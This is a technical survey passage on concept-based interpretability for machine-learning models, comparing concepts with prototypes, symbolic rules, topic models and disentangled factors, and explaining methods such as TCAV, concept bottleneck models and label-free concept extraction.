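# How concept-based interpretability differs from prototypes, symbolic AI, topic models and disentangled representations

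## Five kinds of readable unit in a machine-learning model

Concept-based interpretability methods explain a machine-learning model's output using ideas people already have names for, such as "striped" or "red wing". Some search a trained model for traces of these ideas, while others build the model so that it has to compute its answer from them. Both address the problem that a modern image classifier turns a photograph into an answer through thousands of intermediate numbers, and people can't tell from those numbers why it gave that answer.

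Four other research traditions also put a readable part inside a model, called a "unit" here. Prototype methods explain an output through examples, and symbolic AI explains it through rules over discrete terms. Topic models describe a collection of documents by its themes. Work on disentangled representations tries to separate the independent ways data vary, such as position and colour.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) lists prototype networks and neuro-symbolic systems as types of concept method. In neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network extracts symbols and a reasoner applies rules to them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 works, uses a narrower category and contrasts prototype networks with models that predict explicit concepts. Formal definitions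 of "concept" also vary. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), for instance, defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects.

### Representations, encoders and labels

A model receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, which comes to 150,528 numbers for a 224-by-224 image with three colour channels. The encoder is the part of the model that maps this raw input to a different list of numbers, the representation, from which the rest of the model computes its output. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a bird classifier whose encoder reduces the photograph to a 7-by-7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position, depending on the version. Nobody decided in advance what any of those numbers should stand for. Training adjusted the encoder to serve the task, so the representation contains whatever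 helped with that task.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the resulting gap mathematically. A model's state is described in a space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations (the numbers a network computes internally). People think in another space, E_h, whose axes are human concepts. An interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h that translates from the first space to the second. Kim and colleagues expect the translation to be imperfect, since it may miss part of what the model does and cannot cover every concept a person might have. They were writing about concepts, but the other four traditions fit reasonably well if E_h holds examples, rule terms, themes or factors instead.

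How a unit gets its meaning depends a good deal on labels. In supervised learning, people label each training example with the right answer, and training adjusts the model to reproduce those labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, so the training procedure searches for structure in the data itself, such as words that often appear together.

The standard collection of bird photographs in this field comes from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and online workers annotated each photograph with 312 yes/no attributes, most of them the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Chen and colleagues trained their network on the species names alone, with no labels marking a wing or a beak. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the attributes as well, training on triples of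 photograph, attributes and species. Both models are called supervised, although only Koh and colleagues supervised the units as well as the output, so the term alone does not specify which parts of a model were trained with labels.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Researchers can get readable units in two ways. They can restrict the model's form so that its output has to pass through units a person can read, or they can leave a finished model unchanged and fit an explanation to it, which is called post-hoc explanation.

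Koh and colleagues' model is a simple case of the first kind. It has the form f(g(x)), where x is the photograph, g(x) is a short list of concept values such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and f computes the species from that list alone. The list that explains the prediction is therefore also a step in calculating it. If a birdwatcher corrects one of the values, f may return a different species.

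In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against the second kind. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation used alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from a person's age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an imitation that uses race could copy the predictions fairly well even though the model itself does not use race.

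The argument applies most strongly when the explanation is a second model trained to imitate the first. It applies less directly to methods that examine the original model's activations, although those can mislead in other ways. Kim and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep post-hoc methods as an option, which is that people who already have an accurate working model may find it costly to replace.

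Models built to be readable offer only what Knab and colleagues call "selective interpretability". A person can follow the step from "red wing" to the species, but the step from pixels to "red wing" is as obscure as in any other network.

### Why pixels were not enough

The saliency map is one of the most popular post-hoc explanations for image models. It is a picture showing how much a small change in each pixel's value would change the score of a given class, with the most influential pixels standing out.

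*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives an example of what such a map leaves out. A model tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive", and the saliency map highlights the car's pixels. The model may have responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", and the map fits all three explanations equally well. The explanations imply different results for other photographs, so the map doesn't help a user predict how the model will treat the next one. If "red" mattered, a tomato may well come out positive and a blue sports car may not. If "car" mattered, it should be the other way round.

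In Rudin's example, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph of a dog looks essentially the same as the map of evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network's evidence lies in the picture, but not what the network does with it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can get the right answer from saliency maps. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a word into each as a caption, and trained four networks on versions of the set that differed in how reliable the captions were. To estimate whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they ran it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. Then they showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of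 the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment was small, with two kinds of saliency map and three classes of object, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. But the task was also easy, because the two candidate causes were in different parts of the image, whereas "red" and "car" occupy the same pixels in a picture of a red car.

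Higher-level units are supposed to separate such candidates. If a model has one unit for "red" and another for "car", a person can check which of them the output depends on. This helps only if the unit named "red" responds to red things. Much of the trouble in this field comes from grounding, the link between a unit's name and the inputs that activate it.

### One photograph in five descriptions

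Imagine a photograph of a red-winged blackbird with the caption "a black bird with a red patch on its wing, perched in reeds at the water's edge". This caption is invented because the example needs one that mentions the background. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, collected ten captions for every photograph in the bird dataset, but they asked the writers to leave out the background.

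A concept-based model gives the photograph a score for a named property, such as 0.9 for "red wing". Koh and colleagues used 112 such attributes and predicted the species from them with a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum for each species. People first decided to record wing colour, and training then pushed one number in the network to match their labels. Kim and colleagues' post-hoc method also starts with a property that a person has in mind. The analyst collects pictures that show the property, and the method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from random pictures.

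A prototype network describes the bird by comparing patches of its photograph with patches of training photographs and scoring their similarity. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species ten prototypes and set every prototype equal to a patch from a real training image, so that each one can be shown as a picture. In their example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. For the blackbird, the network might match the wing to a stored wing. The match doesn't come with a name, and the sports-car problem returns on a smaller scale. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) raise it in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* for a patch from a white pelican, where the match could rest on the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's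 shape.

In a symbolic system the same fact appears as red_wing(x), a term that can be true or false of any object x and that takes part in rules:

red_wing(x) ∧ black_body(x) → red_winged_blackbird(x)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) gives an example with the same structure, in which a classifier finds "long train" and "freight train" in a network's activations and a rule concludes "long freight train". The reasoner uses only the form of the rule. A programmer could rename red_wing to p17 throughout and the same conclusions would follow, so something outside the rules has to connect the term to actual red wings. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network makes that connection.

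A topic model might describe the captioned photograph as 30% a shoreline topic. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, defines a topic as a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. A shoreline topic would give high probability to "water", "reeds", "sand" and "gull", and low probability to nearly everything else. Each document mixes the collection's topics in its own proportions, such as the 30% here. Blei and Jordan (2003), in *Modeling Annotated Data*, extended the method to captioned pictures by giving each topic typical visual features, such as colour and texture, alongside its typical words. The calculation doesn't produce names for the topics, so a person chooses "shoreline" after reading the list of probable words. The topics also depend on the collection, and a model fitted to studio portraits would probably have no shoreline topic. When Blei fitted a model to 17,000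 articles from *Science*, topics on genetics and disease emerged, while the *Yale Law Journal* produced topics on contract law and discrimination.

The fifth description is one number out of a short list. Suppose an encoder compresses the photograph to ten numbers, usually called latent numbers because nobody observes them directly, and a second network, the decoder, redraws the picture from them. Someone then changes the fourth number step by step while holding the other nine fixed. In the decoder's pictures, the bird goes from red through orange to yellow but keeps its shape and pose, so the fourth number evidently tracks hue. This procedure is called a latent traversal. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) applies it to images of galaxies, and in one of the models the fifth latent number followed the galaxy's radius. Hue and radius are generative factors, variables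 that helped cause the image. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes a disentangled representation as one in which changing one latent number corresponds to a change in one factor and leaves the others more or less alone. Bengio, Courville and Vincent had already made this separation a general aim for learned representations in *Representation Learning* (2012), on the grounds that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of one another.

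Repainting the wing yellow affects these descriptions differently. The concept score should drop towards "no". The symbol becomes false, so the rule no longer yields a blackbird. The hue number changes but doesn't indicate presence or absence, since every bird has some hue. The prototype score might fall sharply or hardly at all, depending on whether the original match was based on colour or feather texture. The shoreline share should stay roughly the same, because the reeds and water are still there.

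| Unit | What it is | Who or what fixes its meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A named property of the input | People, usually through labels or chosen examples | Does the input have this property? |
| Prototype | A stored or learned example, often an image patch | The example itself, together with the network's learned measure of similarity | Which known case does this resemble? |
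| Symbol | A discrete term that rules can combine | The rules for its role in reasoning; a network or a person for its link to inputs | What follows from this, given the rules? |
| Topic | A probability distribution over words | Patterns of words across the collection; a reader adds the name | Which themes does this item mix, and in what shares? |
| Disentangled factor | A latent number that tracks one source of variation | The process that produced the data; a person adds the name after varying the number | Where does this input lie along this one dimension? |

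## Deciding what will count as a concept

The definition of a concept as "a named property of the input" can be hard to apply. Suppose a bird classifier groups its training photographs by similarity, without any labels, and one group contains mostly green birds. "Green bird" might already be one of the model's concepts, or it might become one only when a person names the group. Researchers disagree about such cases, partly because they use at least four definitions of "concept".

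### Names, directions and random variables

The most common definition is based on language. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, describe a concept as a notion that people can express in words, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". This covers objects, their parts, colours, materials and properties of a whole scene, such as "sunny". It excludes any pattern that a network relies on but nobody has words for. This can be a limitation, because a radiologist may well recognise a kind of shadow on a scan without having a term for it. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes such cases by distinguishing textual concepts, such as "opacity" and "effusion" for pneumonia, from visual concepts, which are meaningful image features that may have no description in words.

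Another definition locates the concept inside the network. If one layer produces 512 activations for each photograph, each photograph is a point in a space with 512 axes. In the simplest version of the definition, a concept is a single activation. In a more general version, it is a direction, which assigns a weight to every activation. With only two activations and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a photograph with activations 2 and 1 would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 for the concept, and one with activations 0 and 1 would score 0.6. Kim and colleagues' post-hoc method finds a direction called a concept activation vector. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* explains that this vector is perpendicular to the boundary that a simple classifier draws between the concept's examples and other images. Other researchers use clusters of nearby points.

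*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from 2017 to July 2023, describes evidence against the single-activation version. Researchers used a method called Net2Vec to look for concepts in image networks' filters, which are small pattern detectors. Combinations of filters identified concepts better than single filters did, and one filter could encode several concepts.

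Geometric definitions cover patterns that have no name, but they can miss concepts that people find obvious. A direction can represent "striped" only if a flat boundary roughly separates the activations of striped things from the rest. Poeta and colleagues also describe concept activation regions, which allow curved boundaries. In some settings, region-based scores show a strong association between a concept and a class where the direction-based score is low, so an analyst's conclusion about whether a concept matters can depend on the choice of geometry. The method's developers argue that the region-based scores are more accurate, but Lee and colleagues note that a nonlinear link between a concept and the activations is harder to interpret. They also point out that a concept's representation includes both something a person can understand, such as example images or text, and the matching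 pattern in the activations, so by their account a direction with no words or examples attached is incomplete.

A third definition treats a concept as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on which input happens to come up. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, begin with a variable C_red that equals 1 if an object belongs to the set of red things and 0 otherwise. When membership is uncertain, a function g_red gives its probability instead:

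g_red(x) = P(C_red = 1 | X = x)

For some object x this might be 0.9. Concept bottleneck models typically produce such numbers. The definition extends to concepts that are not yes/no questions. For example, "digit" can take ten values, and "red intensity" can take any value between 0 and 1.

Defining a concept as a random variable is mathematically convenient, but it excludes almost nothing. The number of pixels with an odd value is also a random variable, and nobody would want an explanation that used it. The scores can be ambiguous too. Knab and colleagues observe that values between 0 and 1 may express either uncertainty or partial presence. A score of 0.5 for "red wing" could mean that the model cannot tell whether the wing is red, or that half of the wing is red. Someone correcting the score needs to know which meaning applies.

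### Concepts as matching sets of sentences and objects

Formal concept analysis, a branch of applied mathematics, defines a concept through words and things together. Wille (2005), in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, traces the idea to a philosophical tradition in which every concept has an extension and an intension. The extension consists of all the objects that fall under the concept, and the intension consists of all the attributes those objects share. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* applies the idea to machine learning, with sentences in place of attributes. Four printed figures are enough to show how it works:

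| Object | "black" | "numeral" | "one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black disc | yes | no | no |
| Black 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| White 1 | no | yes | yes |
| White 2 | no | yes | no |

The sentence "black" is true of two objects, the black disc and the black 1. It is also the only sentence true of both, because "numeral" and "one" are false of the disc. The set of sentences and the set of objects therefore determine each other, which makes the pair ({black}, {black disc, black 1}) a concept.

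The black 1 and the white 1 satisfy the sentence "one", but both are also numerals, so the return step gives {numeral, one} and the concept is the pair that contains both sentences. The black disc alone isn't the extension of a concept, because the only sentence true of it is "black", which is also true of the black 1. Of the 16 possible groups of the four objects, counting the empty one, only five are the extension of a concept.

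In symbols, β(T) is the set of objects that satisfy every sentence in T, and γ(M) is the set of sentences that are true of every object in M. A pair (T, M) is a concept if

M = β(T) and T = γ(M).

Adding a sentence to T either shrinks the set of objects or leaves it unchanged, so concepts form a hierarchy. In the table, "one" lies below "numeral" because every 1 is a numeral.

A concept in this sense does not need its own name. Wille gives a table of 22 English words for bodies of water, from "trickle" to "sea", against eight attributes. One of the resulting concepts groups tarns, lakes, pools, seas and lagoons as natural, stagnant and constant waters, though English has no everyday word for exactly that group.

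However, every concept depends on the table. Without the white 2, "numeral" and "one" would apply to the same objects, and the analysis would merge them. It would also merge "red wings" and "black body" in a collection of photographs where every bird had either both or neither.

Matching sets can also be used to check translations. According to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a translation is sound if the new word applies to the same objects as the old one. Translating "black" as the French word "noir" is sound because both words apply to the black disc and the black 1. Translating it as "un", French for "one", is unsound because "un" does not apply to the disc. Someone who checked only the black 1 would miss the mistake, because both French words apply to it.

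Naming a unit in a network is a translation of this kind. An analyst who labels an activation "red wing" implies that it is high for the photographs people would describe that way. If it is also high for red berries, the label is unsound, but the analyst won't find out without testing pictures of berries. Nobody can test every possible input. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of images with 10 by 10 pixels, each on or off, which have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

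### A person's concepts and the causes of an image

People may sort objects in ways that don't match how the objects were produced. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish an image's generative factors from human concepts, the aspects of the image that matter to the person looking at it and that people give names to.

A difference can be real without being useful in an explanation. For example, a colour-blind viewer may be unable to distinguish certain wavelengths of light that helped cause an image. An explanation that relied on the difference between those wavelengths would not help this viewer.

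A ripe apple is an example of the opposite mismatch. Biological processes in the tree make the apple look ripe, but most people know little about them and instead notice that the apple is red. Marconato and colleagues argue that redness describes the apple's appearance rather than causing it, and that people find this description useful for evolutionary and cultural reasons. Most people could not interpret a model whose units matched the biological processes exactly, even though it would represent the causes correctly. They could interpret a model with a unit for "red", although that unit would not correspond to any of the causes.

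What counts as a concept also varies from person to person. An explanation for a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which may be useless to a patient. People may also understand the same word differently. Wille describes interviews in which 48 young people explained why goods differ in price. The answers of 10- and 11-year-olds included size and beauty, while 18- and 19-year-olds mostly cited production costs and supply and demand. A model trained on one group's labels for "overpriced" might well confuse the other group.

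This is a practical problem for standard datasets, whose labels reflect the annotators' concepts rather than the eventual user's. A unit needs to have the same meaning as the human concept whose name it shares, which Marconato and colleagues call "alignment".

### Choosing concepts and detecting them

Knab and colleagues divide the work of obtaining concepts into two parts. The first, concept semantics, is choosing which concepts the model should use and defining what each one means. It produces a list S = (s₁, …, s_K) of K meanings. The second, concept grounding, is connecting those concepts to patterns in the data so that the model can detect them in a new input. It produces a function h_S that turns the encoder's output into K numbers, one for each meaning.

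The list of concepts and the detectors for them can fail separately. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, a model that classifies rooms gives "bed" a score of 0.8 for a photograph of a living room without a bed. The list is fine, but the detector is wrong. If the list had left out "bed", the model might confuse living rooms with bedrooms even if every detector worked perfectly, and training the detectors further would not help.

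Researchers can do the two parts in either order. Working top-down, they choose the concepts first and then build detectors for them, as Koh and colleagues did with the bird attributes. Working bottom-up, they use an algorithm to find recurring patterns, such as the group of green birds, and then have a person or a language model name them. The main risk in top-down work is that the detector responds to something other than the named property. In bottom-up work, a name may fit only part of the pattern, for instance if the "green bird" group also includes brown birds photographed against leaves.

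This distinction helps with a disagreement about concept bottleneck models. According to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, the design of these models ensures that their concepts keep the user's meanings, because the models are forced to use concepts from the user's vocabulary. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues instead that a person can't check what the learned concepts mean, because the part of the model that predicts them is a black box.

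The second view seems closer to the truth. Using the user's vocabulary settles what the concept names mean, but not whether the model's values for those concepts match those meanings. Marconato and colleagues point to cases where a concept's value still carried information about something else, even though people had labelled every concept.

### Whether prototypes and clusters are concepts

Poeta and colleagues recognise four types of concept. Symbolic concepts are attributes that people define, such as "beak". Unsupervised concept bases are clusters of similar samples, such as the green birds. Prototypes are training samples or parts of them, and textual concepts are pieces of written descriptions of the classes. The review includes prototypes because they are "higher-level terms than input features". Its search terms already reflected this choice by accepting papers that mentioned either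 "concept-based" or "prototype".

Several other works use the word "concept" broadly. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) groups the explanations of prototype networks with concept-based ones, on the assumption that people can identify a concept from a few examples. Marconato and colleagues also list prototype networks among concept-based models.

Knab and colleagues distinguish prototype networks from concept bottleneck models but accept "concept-based" as an umbrella term for both. They set self-explaining neural networks and sparse autoencoders apart in the same way. Self-explaining neural networks learn a set of basic concepts that need not match any human meaning, and sparse autoencoders rewrite a trained network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set.

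Formal concept analysis cannot settle what counts as a concept, because its definition is too broad. Poeta and colleagues follow the computer scientist Joseph Goguen in calling it the broadest possible, and it can accommodate all four of their types of concept, depending on what one lists as an attribute. For example, "resembles this stored beak" could be an attribute just as well as "black".

Being higher-level than pixels is a weak test, though, because the activations deep inside any image network also pass it, and people can't read those. Marconato and colleagues mention known cases in which units of supposedly concept-based models responded to parts of the input with no obvious meaning. A better argument for the broad usage is that people can sometimes recognise a pattern before they have a word for it, as the radiologist does.

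The choice of definition matters to anyone who needs a system. In the selection guide by Poeta and colleagues, the options depend on whether users can modify the model and whether they have data with labelled concepts. For someone who can modify the model but has no labels, the options include clusters and prototypes. The resulting model is concept-based under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because its parts are unnamed and somebody still has to work out what they are.

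Evaluation also depends on whether people have labelled the concepts. If they have, researchers can measure concept error, the distance between the model's concept values and the labels. Otherwise, they need substitutes such as purity, which measures whether a discovered concept covers only one class. High purity does not guarantee a sensible concept, since a watermark that appeared only on photographs of one species would be perfectly pure.

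The choice also affects what users can correct. A birdwatcher can overrule a concept bottleneck model's value for "red wing", but a prototype's similarity score doesn't indicate whether the bird has a particular trait, so they can't correct it in the same way.

Some researchers combine concepts with prototypes. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* describes a model with a table that links each prototype to a picture and a set of concept values. A person can look up the pictures that go with a concept to see what it means in the model. Concepts serve as words and prototypes as the things those words refer to, much like the sentences and objects of formal concept analysis.

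The narrower usage is safer for choosing or judging a system. Under this usage, a prototype or cluster is only a candidate concept until a person has named it and checked which inputs it covers. Lee and colleagues come close to this position. They count prototype networks among the methods that look for concepts without labels, but add that people still have to label what these methods find.

### Prototypes in psychology

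The word "prototype" causes some confusion because psychologists already used it for a theory of how people represent concepts. An earlier theory held that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch proposed that people categorise things by a prototype, a set of properties that members typically have. Birds typically fly, but a penguin still counts as a bird because it has enough of the other properties. In experiments, people were slower and less accurate at classifying atypical members, which supported the idea that typicality matters.

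Another theory is that people remember a few exemplars, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new objects with them. Many psychologists now accept that people use both kinds of information, along with their knowledge of how things work.

Chen and colleagues' prototypes are closer to exemplars than to Rosch's prototypes, because each one matches a patch from a single training photograph. In psychology, prototype and exemplar theories are both proposals about what people store when they have a concept, so prototypes and exemplars are not alternatives to concepts.

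Rosch's findings also make concept scores harder to interpret. A penguin is fully a bird, but not a typical one. If a model gives a penguin a score of 0.6 for "bird", the score may reflect how atypical penguins are rather than uncertainty about whether they are birds.

### A checklist for a proposed concept

A person who wants to know whether a unit deserves to be called a concept can check four things:

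- Name: which words go with the unit, and do its intended users understand them in the same way as the people who chose them?
- Extension: which inputs fall under it, and which similar ones do not? For "red wing", someone has to decide about orange wings and about black wings with a small red patch.
- Test of presence: what calculation turns an input into a value for this unit, and does a middling value indicate doubt, partial presence or an untypical case?
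- Role in the output: does the model's answer depend on the unit? A direction may separate striped images from plain ones very well even if the classifier makes no use of it, and Poeta and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee that a model uses the concepts in its explanation.

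## Obtaining concepts from labels, from language models and from activations

Methods for obtaining concepts differ mainly in whether they define the concepts before or after training. Some define them before training, using people's labels or a language model's list. Others define them after training, using example pictures or names for patterns that an algorithm has found.

### Directions from examples

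Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2017, along with a test of whether a network's output depends on the concept. They called it TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the network's training data.
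2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each of many zebra photographs, calculate whether a tiny step along v would raise the network's zebra score.
5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would. This is the TCAV score.
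6. Repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the result unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The fourth step uses a directional derivative. Let a(x) be the activations for photograph x, and let h be the function that computes the zebra score from them. The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. With two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so a step towards "striped" raises the score. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a weak influence on every photograph scores higher than one with a strong influence on half of them.

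The repetition matters because a linear classifier produces a direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. A meaningless direction is as likely to raise the zebra score as to lower it, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5 over many runs. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

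Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on the networks trained on captioned pictures, where they roughly knew the right answer. People had misread these networks' saliency maps. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched how well each network did without the captions. This is good evidence for the method, although a caption and a cab are easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

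An analyst can use TCAV to investigate a model's errors. One network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, which is consistent with the error. The doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

TCAV needs no retraining, and 30 pictures per concept were enough in one experiment. However, the direction it learns represents whatever the example pictures have in common, which may differ from the name the analyst gave them. For example, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, and the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the direction partly represented suits.

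Researchers now use simpler versions of the same idea on language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, describes two. A linear probe is a linear classifier on activations, much as in step 3. Difference-in-means doesn't need a classifier. Its direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. If texts about baseball average (3, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). To score a new text, Wu and colleagues scale the direction to length 1 and take its dot product with the text's activations.

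Negative examples are important. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fitted a region to each concept from 50 positive examples alone, using their average direction, the widest angle from it and the range of their lengths. The regions held about 94% of new positive examples. But for visual concepts, only 50 to 55% of the pictures inside a region showed the concept, depending on the model, even though half the pictures in the whole sample did. For concepts defined by particular words, the figure was 79%.

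### Bottlenecks from labelled training data

A concept activation vector can only capture what a network has already learned in a form that a linear classifier can detect. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations of an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% of the attribute values wrong, while concept bottleneck models, which learn from attribute labels during training, got about 3% wrong.

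To build such a model, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to k neurons, one per concept, and adds a loss that pushes each neuron towards its concept's label. In the model's form f(g(x)), g is the network up to that layer and f is the rest. Write L_C for the error of the predicted concepts against their labels c, and L_Y for the error of the output against the right answer y. There are three ways to train the pair:

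- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). So f learns from the true concept values, although in use it receives g's predictions.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and f then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g's predictions as its input.
- Joint: g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that is not trained to predict the concepts, and as λ grows very large, joint training becomes equivalent to sequential training.

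Koh and colleagues compared the three on birds and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the model had to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. The knee figures below are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical size of a mistake.

| Training | Species error | Bird attribute error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
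| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network, concepts read by linear probes | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees. Joint training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on birds, because it can adjust the concepts to suit the output. But this adjustment can also make a concept's number carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) infers leakage from joint models with a single concept, which predicted the target far better than a predictor given that concept's true value.

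According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because f learns from perfect concept values and then has to work with noisy ones. Koh and colleagues found this penalty on the knee data but not on the bird data. Sequential training avoids the mismatch and limits leakage, so it is a sensible default when the concept names need to be trustworthy.

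In all three versions, the output depends on the input only through the concepts, so two photographs with the same concept values get the same prediction, however different they look. This reduces accuracy unless the list of concepts captures everything in the photograph that is relevant to the answer. If two species shared all 112 attributes, no choice of f could tell them apart. The concepts need not cause the output, though. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause arthritis.

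Some designs drop this assumption. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes a version of the "post-hoc" bottleneck, which developers add to a trained network. In this version, f receives the raw activations as well as the concept values. The model keeps its original accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

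Newer bottlenecks are often built on a large pretrained encoder. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabeled images, Rocchi and colleagues' bottleneck identified 84.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 80.1% for Koh and colleagues' joint model.

### Concept lists and labels from language models

Labelling takes a lot of work. The bird dataset needed about 3.7 million yes/no answers, and they still contain mistakes. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A photograph of a crow is then labelled as showing black wings even if leaves hide them.

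Language models can replace some of this work. Rocchi and colleagues describe a method called Label-Free CBM, in which a developer gives the names of the classes to the language model GPT-3 and has it list distinguishing features, such as "red feathers" or "curved beak". The next step relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders trained so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar lists of numbers. CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a direction, and its image encoder turns each photograph into activations a. Each concept's value is then

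ĉ = σ(a · d + b)

where d is the phrase's direction, b is an offset and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses only the class labels.

A developer can also have a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, annotate the training images, and then train an ordinary bottleneck on the annotations. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Rocchi and colleagues took 5,305 concepts annotated this way, each with a confidence score. After they dropped low-confidence annotations and rare concepts, 3,545 remained.

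These methods make it possible to build bottlenecks for subjects that nobody has labelled, but there is less reason to trust the concept names. Rocchi and colleagues warn that an image encoder may not detect the concepts a language model proposes, in which case the values don't match their names. In Label-Free CBM, no part of the training compares the "curved beak" value with actual curved beaks, so training will reward the value even if it helps to identify hawks for some other reason.

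High accuracy is weak evidence that a model's concepts are right. In Rocchi and colleagues' comparison, Label-Free CBM, which uses no concept labels, identified 74.3% of the birds correctly. Their own bottlenecks, trained on human attribute labels, scored 72.8%, 69.7% and 84.4% with three different encoders, so Label-Free CBM beat two of the three. Filtering annotations by the annotating model's confidence is also a weak check, since the model may be confident in wrong annotations. A developer who relies on machine-made concepts should have people label at least a sample of the images and compare their labels with the machine's.

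### Discovering patterns and then naming them

Discovery methods start from activations alone. Suppose an encoder turns n photographs into n rows of activations, which form a matrix A. Rocchi and colleagues show that most discovery methods look for two smaller pieces whose product approximates it:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the weights that rebuild one photograph's activations from those directions. The methods differ in the restrictions they put on Z and D.

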